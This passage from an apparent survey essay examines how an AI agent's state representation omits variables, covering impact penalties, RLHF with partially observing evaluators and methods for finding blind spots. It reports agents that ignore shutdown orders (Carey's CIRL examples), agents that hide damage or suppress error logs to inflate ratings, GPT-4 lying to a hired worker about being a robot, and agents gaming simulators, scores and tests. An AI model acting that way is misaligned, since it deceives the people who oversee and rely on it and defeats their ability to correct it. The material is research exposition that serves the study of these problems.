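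Relative reachability, the version Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how much harder other states are to reach than they would have been from the baseline. It discourages irreversible actions without anyone having to name them. For example, the box-pushing robot cannot pull, so a box that it pushes into a corner is stuck there. The penalty would give the robot a reason to keep boxes away from corners, even if its designer had never thought about corners.

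The same robot would still dirty the rug. A stain changes neither the robot's description of the room nor which other descriptions it can reach, so the penalty is zero for any value of $\lambda$. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that such methods rely heavily on how well the agent's state represents the world. They add that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond simple grid worlds, and that the choice of baseline strongly affects the results.

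Related methods have the same limit. Attainable utility, which generalizes relative reachability, penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other objectives, but a designer has to express those objectives in terms the agent can represent. In a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked. If it can't find a plan, it asks a person which of those features it may change, but it can only ask about features in its model.

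### An agent that stops deferring to people

An agent that learns what people want from their instructions doesn't need a complete written objective. It can have a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that continuing would be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this reason can disappear if the agent's set of possible rewards omits the true one.

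In his example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. A person knows which value is correct and advises the agent. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent treats the risky action as worth 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so this agent takes the risky action whatever the person advises. In 5% of all cases the agent has the error and the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average outcome. Even with the best possible advice, the average is −1.05.

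An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on. It assigns zero probability to a loss of 50, so the person's order cannot raise that probability.

Carey considers several repairs. If the programmers force the agent to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent will take a route on which the switch is unavailable if there is one. A large reward for shutting down makes a working agent shut down too, so it does nothing useful. The designers could instead make the shutdown reward exactly equal to the reward the agent would expect after passing the switch. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the agent's expected reward, but it fails if avoiding the switch raises that reward even slightly.

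Another of his examples involves merged actions instead of a wrong reward. One proposed safeguard has an agent follow orders for a while, check how well it predicts them, and defer permanently if it predicts them badly. Suppose the person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the agent's model treats the two as one. The agent predicts every order correctly and passes the check. It then acts on its own, and if its single action always produces the worse of the two, it causes harm each time. If the better action was shutting down, the agent could ignore the order indefinitely.

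These examples show that the failure is possible, but their 10% error rate and loss of 50 are invented. Earlier theorems had shown that an agent does no harm on average by departing from advice if its beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. Carey does not dispute this, but he thinks designers are unlikely to meet the condition. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being about whether treating human orders this way is a feature or a bug. Disobedience can be useful when the person giving the orders makes a mistake, but it can be harmful when the designer has made one. Making the agent less certain about the reward also has a drawback, because too much uncertainty can make a system perform poorly (*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020).

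Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on one reward. It proves that, across a class of problems in which an agent can shut down or can tamper with its own reward, no single reward function can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction. It instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the task cannot outweigh safety. However, a rule against causing damage can still exclude only the damage that the agent predicts.

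### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies widely use to train language models, people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns to score well on that model. The agent's model may have every variable it needs while the evaluator's view lacks one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand for staying in front of the ball, because that looked like a grasp.

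Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what an agent learns from such feedback. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $O(s)$ the part the evaluator sees, and $G(s)$ the true value to her. $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability she gives to $s'$ having happened. Standard RLHF then rewards the agent for

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

which is how good the events look to her.

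Suppose the box-pushing robot can now see the whole floor, but its owner sees the floor only after the delivery. As before, a push is worth 10 on boards and −100 on a rug, and a detour is worth 6. The robot can hide a stain by turning the rug over. If the delivery is quick and the floor looks clean, the owner assigns probability $p$ to a hidden stain, so she values what she sees at $10 - 110p$.

If $p$ is 1%, a push looks worth 8.9 and a detour only 6. The robot learns to push over the rug and hide the stain, although doing so is actually worth −100. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent scores better by making the evaluator overestimate it more.

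If $p$ is 10%, a push looks worth −1, so the robot learns to take the detour every time, even on bare boards, where pushing would be better and there would be nothing to hide. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator will underestimate it less. The switch from one failure to the other happens when $p$ is about 3.6%, the same threshold as in the earlier example.

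Lang and colleagues prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and RLHF leads to a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these two failures. In their examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. If she is too trusting, the agent learns to suppress error messages. If she is too suspicious of a silent log, it learns to print long reports that she would rather not read. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

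The training method could try to correct for the evaluator's beliefs. In four tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given those beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had not given the system enough information.

The owner's feedback shows how such ambiguity arises. Suppose the system knows that $p$ is 1% and that she values a quick delivery with a clean-looking floor at 8.9. A clean push worth 10 and a hidden stain worth −100 would explain this, since $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 8.9$. A clean push worth 8 and a hidden stain worth 98 would also explain it. More ratings of the same view could not rule out the second pair, and a robot that settled on it would stain rugs on purpose.

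Lang and Forré suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether there is a stain, and do not form beliefs about every detail of what happened. This can remove the ambiguity. Say the owner also rates a quick delivery with a visible stain at −100, and that a stain costs her the same whether or not she can see it. If a quick delivery is worth $f$ and a stain adds $g$, then

$$f + g = -100 \qquad\qquad f + 0.01g = 8.9$$

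The only solution is $f = 10$ and $g = -110$, so the system learns that hidden stains are bad without the owner ever seeing one. In general, the evaluator's beliefs about what she sees have to vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré also show that the system can use a different set of features, as long as it can suitably translate them into hers. They propose building such a set from large pretrained models, but their work is theoretical.

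Real evaluators' beliefs may be hard to determine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities also changed which behaviour they preferred. A system that corrects for an evaluator's beliefs would therefore have to account for what she thinks the agent can do, as well as what she can see. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can also go wrong when people see everything but are unsure what will happen next.

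The reward model can have a partial view too. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, an online essay, considers a reward that depends only on the agent's current camera image. Even an ideal judge could not say whether a completely black image is good or bad, because many different situations produce one. A reader's summary of the essay adds the example of a robot that is supposed to collect blue blocks and is rewarded for seeing blue. It may do the job well until someone gives it a brush and blue paint, because it can then get the reward by painting things blue instead.

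*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about RLHF for systems such as language models, which observe a user's words and clicks but not the user's goals or mood. Two conversations with the same latest message can warrant different rewards, but a reward model that receives only that message scores them the same. The paper proposes computing a belief about the hidden state from the whole recorded history and learning rewards from that belief. The belief comes from a learned model of how the hidden state changes, so it can distinguish two users only if that model represents the difference between them.

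## Whether learned representations and language models remove the designer's choice

Few designers of large AI systems now write out a list of variables. Instead, they train a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, on the pixels of camera images or on text. As training adjusts the connections, the units start responding to patterns that nobody specified. Researchers call these patterns learned features, and call the network's description of an input in terms of them a learned representation. If a network can learn that floor coverings matter, the designer of the box-pushing robot may not need to think of rugs.

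### Features that nobody listed

In the essay that Informatica reprinted, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe an early example that Geoffrey Hinton published in 1986. Hinton trained a network on family relationships without giving it the features people usually use to describe them, such as generation and nationality. After training, some units roughly matched those features, but most had no meaning that anyone could state. From some random starting points, the network seemed to learn the relationships without any obvious use of those features.

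*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, quotes David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Over forty days, it found the standard corner openings that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

Go, like chess, is an easy case because a program can have a complete description of it. A living room is harder, but a camera still gives a network far more information than a short list of variables does. The original robot distinguishes 600 states, while a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible versions, some of which differ in the rugs they show.

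Networks can even keep information that their designers expected them to lose. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image, turned aerial photographs into maps and back again. A map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph, yet the system restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the roof looked plain grey on the map. It had encoded the pattern in the map as variations too faint for people to see.

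Language models change the situation more than image networks do, because their training text describes things that no sensor on the robot detects. Suppose a language model plans the robot's route and receives only the two positions, written as text. It has no information about this floor, but it can assign a probability of, say, 10% to there being a rug. The planner then faces partial observability instead of unawareness. With the payoffs used earlier, finding out what is on the floor would be worth 3.6 per run, so the planner has a reason to ask the owner, which the original robot never had. Researchers also use language models to propose missing features to other agents, as a later section describes.

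Training does not remove the limit that merged states impose. A network computes its features from its input, so if a dark rug and dark boards produce the same picture, they also produce the same features. A language model can supply the fact that the two are easily confused, but the agent still needs information beyond the picture to tell which one is present.

### What capable agents have to know

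Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals with several steps, its policy contains a model of its environment. Someone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can extract that model. In 1991 Rodney Brooks had proposed that an agent could behave intelligently without building a model, because the world is its own best model. Nobody would then have to choose a model's variables, but the proof shows that his proposal cannot be true of agents this general.

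Suppose a researcher wants to know what chance the agent's policy implies that a push from a certain square will move the box. The method works like a series of bets:

1. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. It can take action A first, and then succeed if at most $k$ of its next $n$ pushes from that square move the box. Or it can take action B first, and then succeed if more than $k$ of them do.
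2. A competent agent starts with the action that commits it to the likelier outcome.
3. The researcher raises $k$ from 0 to $n$ and notes where the agent switches from B to A. If it switches at about 90 out of 100, the implied chance is about 90%.

Let $P$ be the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the extracted one. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

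$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n$ at 1,001 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the estimate of a 10% chance is off by at most 1.4 percentage points. For an event with a 0.1% chance, the bound is about 0.15 points, which is larger than the chance. The agent could treat that event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited skill or short plans need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action, nobody can extract any useful bound on the transition probabilities from it.

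The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes a room with a vase that can break permanently. The agent must also see the whole state and choose its actions without randomness. In the researchers' experiments, the method still recovered accurate models from agents that were much less competent than the theorem requires, so its conditions may be stricter than necessary.

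*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between A and B would get at least half the best possible success rate on these bets while knowing nothing about the box.

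In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent must remember when its observations are incomplete. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. Its regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve. The agent only needs low regret on average across the tests, so it can do badly on some of them.

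Suppose the box-pushing robot has two histories that end with the same camera picture. In one, the owner complained about a stain yesterday, and the chance that a push will cause damage is 90%. In the other there was no complaint, and the chance is 10%. If the robot's memory treats the two histories as the same, it has to bet the same way in both. It will then be right half the time on average when it could have been right 90% of the time, which is a regret of

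$$1 - \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.44$$

So a robot with low regret on such tests must remember the complaint, regardless of who designed the robot or how its memory is structured. This result supports the view that an agent's competence can replace a designer's list of variables.

But the theorem has the same weakness as the robot that learned accurate averages. If only 1% of the tests involve a pair of histories like this, merging them adds about 0.0044 to the average regret. A robot whose average regret is 0.005 could therefore have forgotten the complaint. If no test involves damage, forgetting it adds no regret. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

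Another of Nayebi's results applies to two agents that both have almost no regret on the same tests and draw no distinctions those tests don't need. Under some technical conditions, the two agents must merge exactly the same histories, however different their internal workings are. Whoever chooses the tests for such agents therefore also chooses what they can tell apart.

Richens and colleagues take the set of states as given. For the original robot, these states would be the 600 combinations of two positions. If the robot were competent at reaching all kinds of goals defined by those positions, the theorem would imply that it had an accurate model of how boxes move, but would not imply anything about rugs.

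### Whether broad knowledge settles what is relevant

McCarthy's puzzle-solver objected that the rowboat might leak, and Winograd complained that expert systems had no general knowledge to use when something unplanned happened. A language model can suggest the leak, the broken oar and the bridge upstream in response to one question. This answers the part of the old objection that concerned how much a program could know.

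It is less clear that a model will produce the relevant fact unprompted. The planner could consider rugs, but also wet paint, sleeping cats and loose floorboards. If it asked the owner about a thousand such possibilities before each run, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the penalties would total 10 and cancel the entire reward for a clean push. It needs a way to choose the few worth asking about in this room. Text written by people contains a lot of evidence for that choice, because people mostly mention what matters to them, but it may be a poor guide to an unusual building or a new kind of machine.

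An agent also may not act on what it knows. Dharna and colleagues accept that foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, generalize much better than earlier systems. But they conclude that common sense has not stopped these models from exploiting badly specified goals, and that it sometimes gives them more sophisticated ways to do so. Their examples include chatbots that tailor answers to what users already believe, and models that write code that passes every test but contains subtle security flaws.

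A model that writes insecure code was very likely trained on many explanations of security flaws. If the tests check only whether the code runs correctly, they leave out security even though the model can represent it. Broad knowledge does not help much with this kind of omission, because training rewards the model for passing the tests.

This evidence shows that the problem persists, but not how common it is. *AI Finds A Way* collects cases because they were surprising, and it does not compare models with more general knowledge to models with less. These accounts are consistent with knowledgeable models making far fewer mistakes about relevance than older programs did, but still making some serious ones.

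Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected neural networks to run into the common-sense problem too. They thought a network might require needs and emotions like ours, and a human-like body that could be injured in the same ways, before it would share people's sense of what is reasonable. Language models now handle many everyday questions about liquids, furniture and social occasions without any of these, so the strong form of the prediction looks wrong, at least for questions that people can put into words.

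### Where the choice has gone

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also made a narrower argument, which has lasted better. A network has to generalize, which means giving the right output for new inputs of the same type as its examples, and somebody has to decide what counts as the same type. For example, if every rug in the training pictures is red and all the boards are brown, the network might classify a grey rug as boards. Its designer would call this an error, but the network may have learned a consistent rule about redness that fits the training pictures as well as the intended rule does.

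Designers in the 1980s dealt with this by building networks that could learn only a limited family of rules. Enough examples eliminated every rule in that family except the one the designer wanted. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the designer had ruled out certain generalizations in advance. They argued that the network would do well in the context the designer had planned for but lack the common sense to adapt to others.

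Present-day networks are much larger and their structure excludes far less, so this restriction has weakened. But when a network can learn more rules, more of those rules fit the same examples. Which rule it learns then depends more on the training data and on the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Adding grey rugs to the pictures would correct the mistake, but someone must first think of adding them. Some developers deliberately remove topics from training data, as a later section describes.

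*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a world model as capturing selected properties of reality that are relevant to its purpose. In a learned model, the loss function largely determines which properties are kept. Suppose a network must compress and reconstruct pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and its loss is the average squared error per pixel. An earring that covers four pixels can account for at most 0.04% of the largest possible error. A network with limited capacity may well omit the earring and use that capacity for the pattern of the wallpaper. If the loss depended on reward instead, the network might omit the wallpaper, but the loss would also not penalize it for omitting a stain that had no effect on reward.

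Designers sometimes have to decide explicitly when two learned descriptions count as different. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game *Pokémon Red* from the screen. To encourage it to explore, its designer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent left its starting room and then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, animated flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and so used one number, rather than a list, to decide which situations to treat as the same.

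Dharna and colleagues note that the agent would have avoided this trap if it had been told only that flowers were present. They add that it might then have found another source of novelty at the higher level of description.

When a language model acts through software, the interface limits what it can see and do, much as a list of variables did for earlier agents. In a 2023 safety evaluation, GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher clicked links and typed text for it. The researchers also gave it an account with a service for hiring people and suggested that it hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had chosen the interface, but once the model could talk to a person, they could not list in advance everything that person might do for it.

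A test gives the same score to any two runs that leave the same record. Suppose an office agent has to book a meeting room, and the test compares the final calendar with the correct one. The agent might delete a colleague's booking to make its own, then discover that another room is free, move its booking there and restore the colleague's. The calendar is now correct, so the agent gets full marks, although the colleague has received two confusing emails and made other plans. If developers train the agent on that score, the training gives it no reason to avoid triggering the emails, even if it can predict their effects.

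### Whether the description is a matter of taste

These decisions can make an agent's states look like an arbitrary way of dividing up the world. When a ghost catches Pac-Man and the game ends, a modeller could treat the result as one state or as a million nearly identical ones, and some theoretical results depend on that choice. With a single game-over state, a far-sighted agent does best to stay alive under most possible reward functions, because that leaves more states it could end up in. If there are a million game-over states with different rewards, the agent will usually do best to run into the ghost.

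A good reply is that the modeller has no such freedom. Engineers have already fixed the form in which the agent receives observations and sends actions, and the game determines what follows each action. If the next observation depends only on the present one and the action, these facts define a single MDP. Whether an agent can distinguish a million versions of the game-over screen depends on its software, and the Pac-Man agent cannot.

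The reply is convincing for an agent that already exists. The original box-pushing robot has 600 states no matter who describes it, and nobody can explain its behaviour by differences it cannot detect. Someone modelling the finished robot therefore has no choice of variables to make, but the robot has 600 states because its designer decided to send it two positions and nothing else.

The condition about the next observation also fails in many real settings, such as the room where the rug stays in one place for weeks. There, the two positions and the latest damage report don't define an MDP, so a modeller has to add hidden state. Nayebi notes that different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length. The robot's construction and observations may therefore be consistent with several descriptions.

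A designer could restore the condition by making the agent's whole history its state. A language model that receives the full transcript of its work so far is roughly in this position. But a transcript only gets longer, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, which violates the assumption in Richens and colleagues' theorem that every state is reachable from every other. Because no state recurs, the agent can learn from experience only by treating different transcripts as alike, and its training determines which ones.

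The way people divide up possibilities may be part of what they value. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an account of human values based only on rewards is incomplete for this reason. Someone who has given up religious dietary laws may still plan lunch by asking "meat or dairy?", and will end up with different meals from someone who asks "spicy or mild?". If this is right, a designer who picks an agent's variables may be building in some of their own values, even when somebody else writes the reward.

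### Using what the designers left out

If an agent's real task depends on what engineers built, that task can differ from the one they intended. This is clearest in simulators. Dharna and colleagues describe two teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers.

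The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for going too far outside them. The teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes and using ramps to get over walls. Later the seekers found they could climb on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp through the edge of the playground, so that nobody could use it.

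Children playing this game don't need a rule against surfing on boxes. The designers left out such rules because they took them for granted, but the agents had no access to that assumption. In this case, the designers' understanding of the simulator was incomplete, and the agents learned from experience that surfing was possible. The box-pushing robot, by contrast, could never learn about the rug.

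In another experiment, researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought competently, and the score did not distinguish its fighting from the agents' own.

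Learned simulators have a different kind of gap. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress the screen of the game *Doom* and a second to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller to avoid fireballs entirely inside these predictions. In some early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, and it could make a fireball vanish as it formed, though neither trick works in the real game.

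This model was still wrong in places, even though nobody had chosen its variables by hand. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a controller usually succeeds by reaching situations unlike those in the training data, where the predictions are unreliable. Their controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which gave it more ways to find these situations than a player who sees only the screen has. A gap in a model might never matter if the agent stayed away from it, but training inside the model rewards the agent for finding gaps that raise its score.

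Physical equipment doesn't solve the problem. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to design a circuit that would generate a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. The algorithm produced a circuit that scored nearly perfectly but generated no steady signal. The circuit was using the tracks on its board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The scoring procedure sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and over that time the radio waves looked steady enough.

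The researchers' description of the circuit had no variable for nearby computers, and the algorithm did not need one. It tried designs and kept those that scored well, so anything in the room that affected the score could become part of the solution. The circuit would presumably have stopped working if someone had switched those computers off, but its score did not show this dependence.

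## How missing variables can be detected

An engineer could have discovered that the circuit was amplifying radio waves by measuring its output for longer or by switching off the nearby computers. Similar methods can reveal variables missing from an agent's model. A person who sees more than the agent does can check its actions, or a program can search the agent's records for patterns that the model doesn't explain.

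### Learning from an expert who sees more

The driving agent that drove on past ambulances had a blind spot. To define the term formally, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let $A(s, a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in the real state $s$, and 0 if it is acceptable. With $\phi$ for the agent's description and $\pi$ for its policy, as before, a description $x$ is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that it stands for:

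$$\exists s:\; \phi(s) = x \;\text{ and }\; A(s, \pi(x)) = 1$$

A blind spot therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as its variables. The box-pushing robot describes rugs and boards the same way whatever it does, but if it always takes the detour and its owner accepts detours, it has no blind spot there.

The method needs an expert who sees the full state, and it has four steps:

1. The expert either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task while the agent records where it would have acted differently.
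2. A program combines the labels for each state in the agent's model, because merged states can receive conflicting labels.
3. A classifier learns from the combined labels to predict blind spots, including in states the expert never labelled.
4. When the agent later acts in the real world, it asks the expert what to do in any state the classifier marks as a blind spot.

The agent asks for help because no change to its policy would let it act differently in merged states.

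An expert can confirm that a state is a blind spot by seeing one unacceptable action there, but can't rule it out, however many acceptable actions they see. Suppose the expert watches the robot push from the same square 30 times and sees no rug. If a rug is there on 10% of runs, the expert would see none in 30 pushes only about 4% of the time, so they have some reason to think the square is safe. But if a rug is there on 1% of runs, they would see none 74% of the time. At that rate, they would have to watch 299 pushes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rug.

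Demonstrations add a different kind of error, because the agent's action can differ from the expert's and still be acceptable. The program that combines the labels first averages them for each state. It uses the averages to estimate how often each kind of label is wrong, uses those error rates to re-estimate each state's label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. If the expert has judged the agent's own actions, the program can also use the fact that a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label.

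Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by calling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the examples of blind spots during training, then adjust the classifier so it doesn't predict too many blind spots.

The method also assumes that blind spots are related to features the agent already has. An agent with no variable for ambulances may still have one for the size or colour of vehicles. Similarly, the robot can learn to ask for help near the sofa if the rug usually lies there.

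### Two games with a hidden danger

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, using a program as the expert. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the more serious mistakes.

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. It knows the positions of the paddle and the fruit but has no variable for the type of fruit. All the fruit in training is good, but in the test version some of the fruit on the right is bad, and the agent loses 100 for being directly under it.

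The classifier's score ranges from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and missed blind spots lower it. When the expert judged the agent's action in randomly chosen states, the classifier scored 0.99 on new states with a strict expert and 0.70 with a lenient one. But people would find it hard to give feedback on random moments of a task. When a lenient expert corrected the agent as it played, the score fell to 0.52.

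In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes, and training rewards it for flying high on the way. In the test version, some pipes are copper and others are steel. Flying high near certain copper pipes costs 100, but the agent cannot see what a pipe is made of. With a lenient expert, the results were:

| How the agent learned when to ask | Score | Share of steps on which it asked |
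|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations without review | −186 | 23% |
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations with review | −373 | 5% |

The agent asked for corrections on only 14% of steps, but this closed 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking. Its score of −125 still means it often flew into danger.

In the reviewed demonstrations, the expert went back over every point where the agent would have acted differently and judged whether the agent's action was acceptable. This review made the results much worse. An expert who knows that a pipe is copper flies low from the start. The agent would have climbed, but climbing a little from a low position does no great harm, so a lenient expert labels these early states as safe. The expert never flies high near a dangerous pipe, so the agent gets no labels from the states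 where it will go wrong. As a result, it flies high and seldom asks for help.

Without the review, the early differences stay marked as possible blind spots. The agent asks for help at those points, the expert tells it to stay low, and it never reaches the dangerous height. The labels are partly wrong, but they keep the agent on the expert's route. Corrections work better because the agent follows its own route until the expert stops it, so the labels come from the states it is likely to visit.

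The results with a strict expert support this explanation. A strict expert rejects every difference, so a review cannot turn a warning into a safe label, and reviewed demonstrations scored −151, close to the −147 for corrections. This explanation doesn't account for why an agent trained on reviewed demonstrations from a lenient expert did even worse than one that never asked. The results table gives no margins of error, so that difference may be due to chance.

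### Choosing which cases to check

Experts have limited time, so it helps if they check the cases where mistakes are most likely. A model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases those are. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies the mistakes that classifiers make with high confidence, which it calls unknown unknowns. For example, a classifier trained only on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to tell them apart by colour, and then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

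The method first groups the classifier's confident predictions by similarity in features and confidence. It then chooses which group to sample from next, and an expert gives the true label of each sampled example. It favours groups that have already produced many mistakes, but also gives extra weight to groups it has sampled little. Choosing between groups is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Unlike a slot machine, a group can run out of mistakes, so the method adjusts its estimates as the expert works through a group.

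The researchers tested this on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The training half contained only black dogs and non-black cats. The groups included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The method sampled the two dog groups often and the white cats much less, because the training data included white cats. It found mistakes more efficiently than checking pictures at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the pictures least like the training data.

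The classifier in this example had access to features such as whiskers and the shape of the nose, but relied on colour. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that their method needs features like these to distinguish the mistakes from other cases. Without them, finding one mistake doesn't help to find the next, and no method can do better than searching at random.

### Inferring which feature an actor cannot see

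A map of blind spots shows where an agent goes wrong, but not which feature it lacks. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, try to infer the missing feature from behaviour. Their observer knows the full state and the best policy, and watches an actor, which can be a person or a machine. The observer assumes that

- the actor cannot see certain features, marked in a list $b$
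- the actor behaves as if each of these features had some particular value
- the actor takes the best action for that version of the situation, except that it acts at random a fraction $\eta$ of the time.

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible list and each level of randomness:

$$P(b, \eta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(b)\,P(\eta) \prod_i \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid o_i)\, \pi^*(a_i \mid s', \eta)$$

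Here $D$ is the record of behaviour, $o_i$ is the part of situation $i$ that the actor can see if $b$ is correct, $s'$ is the situation with the missing values filled in, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy with the random actions mixed in.

Suppose an observer sees the box-pushing robot push over a rug five times in a row. The robot might be unable to see the floor and act as if there were only boards, or it might see the rug and choose the wrong action by accident. If accidents happen 10% of the time, the five pushes are $0.9^5 / 0.1^5$, or 59,049, times as likely if the robot cannot see the floor. If accidents happen 40% of the time, the pushes are only 7.6 times as likely. A robot that cannot see the floor needs a new sensor or variable, while one that makes accidental errors may only need more training.

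In one experiment, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could not see colour and treated every object as green. It also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the method assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour was the only missing feature. It also inferred that the agent treated objects as green. However, it estimated that the agent acted at random 40% of the time, the highest rate it considered. Fixing this rate in advance did not solve the problem. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time but the method assumed 1%, it attributed the extra errors to blind spots that did not exist.

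In the other experiment, people in a mock kitchen studied recipes for three dishes for two minutes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory. The salt and sugar were not labelled. About 24% of the participants' actions were errors, but only 7% were errors caused by confusing the two. The method identified the exact set of hidden ingredient locations, out of about 470 possibilities, about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. It also correctly inferred that people tended to think the salt was sugar.

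These results are good for such noisy data, but the observer had to start with a complete list of features. If rugs are missing from the observer's list too, the method can only attribute the robot's mistakes to chance or to some other feature.

### Testing whether the past still matters

An agent without an expert can check whether earlier observations help to predict the next one even when it knows the present state, a clue that Innes and Lascarides described. If the owners decide about the rug only once every 100 runs, the robot could compare each damage report with the one before. It would find that the next push does damage after about 99% of damaging pushes but only about 0.1% of clean ones.

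This comparison is harder when the state has many variables and their effects are complicated. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a statistical test for such cases. One program uses the present state and action to predict the next state, and another uses them to guess the previous state and action. If the present state contains everything relevant, the errors of the two programs should be unrelated:

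$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_t, a_t)\big)\big(g(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) - \hat g(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big] = 0$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are functions of the next and previous steps, and $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ are the programs' estimates of them. The test tries many choices of $f$ and $g$ and rejects the Markov property if any of the averages is too far from zero. The equation holds even if one of the two programs is inaccurate, so a poor prediction is less likely to look like a missing variable.

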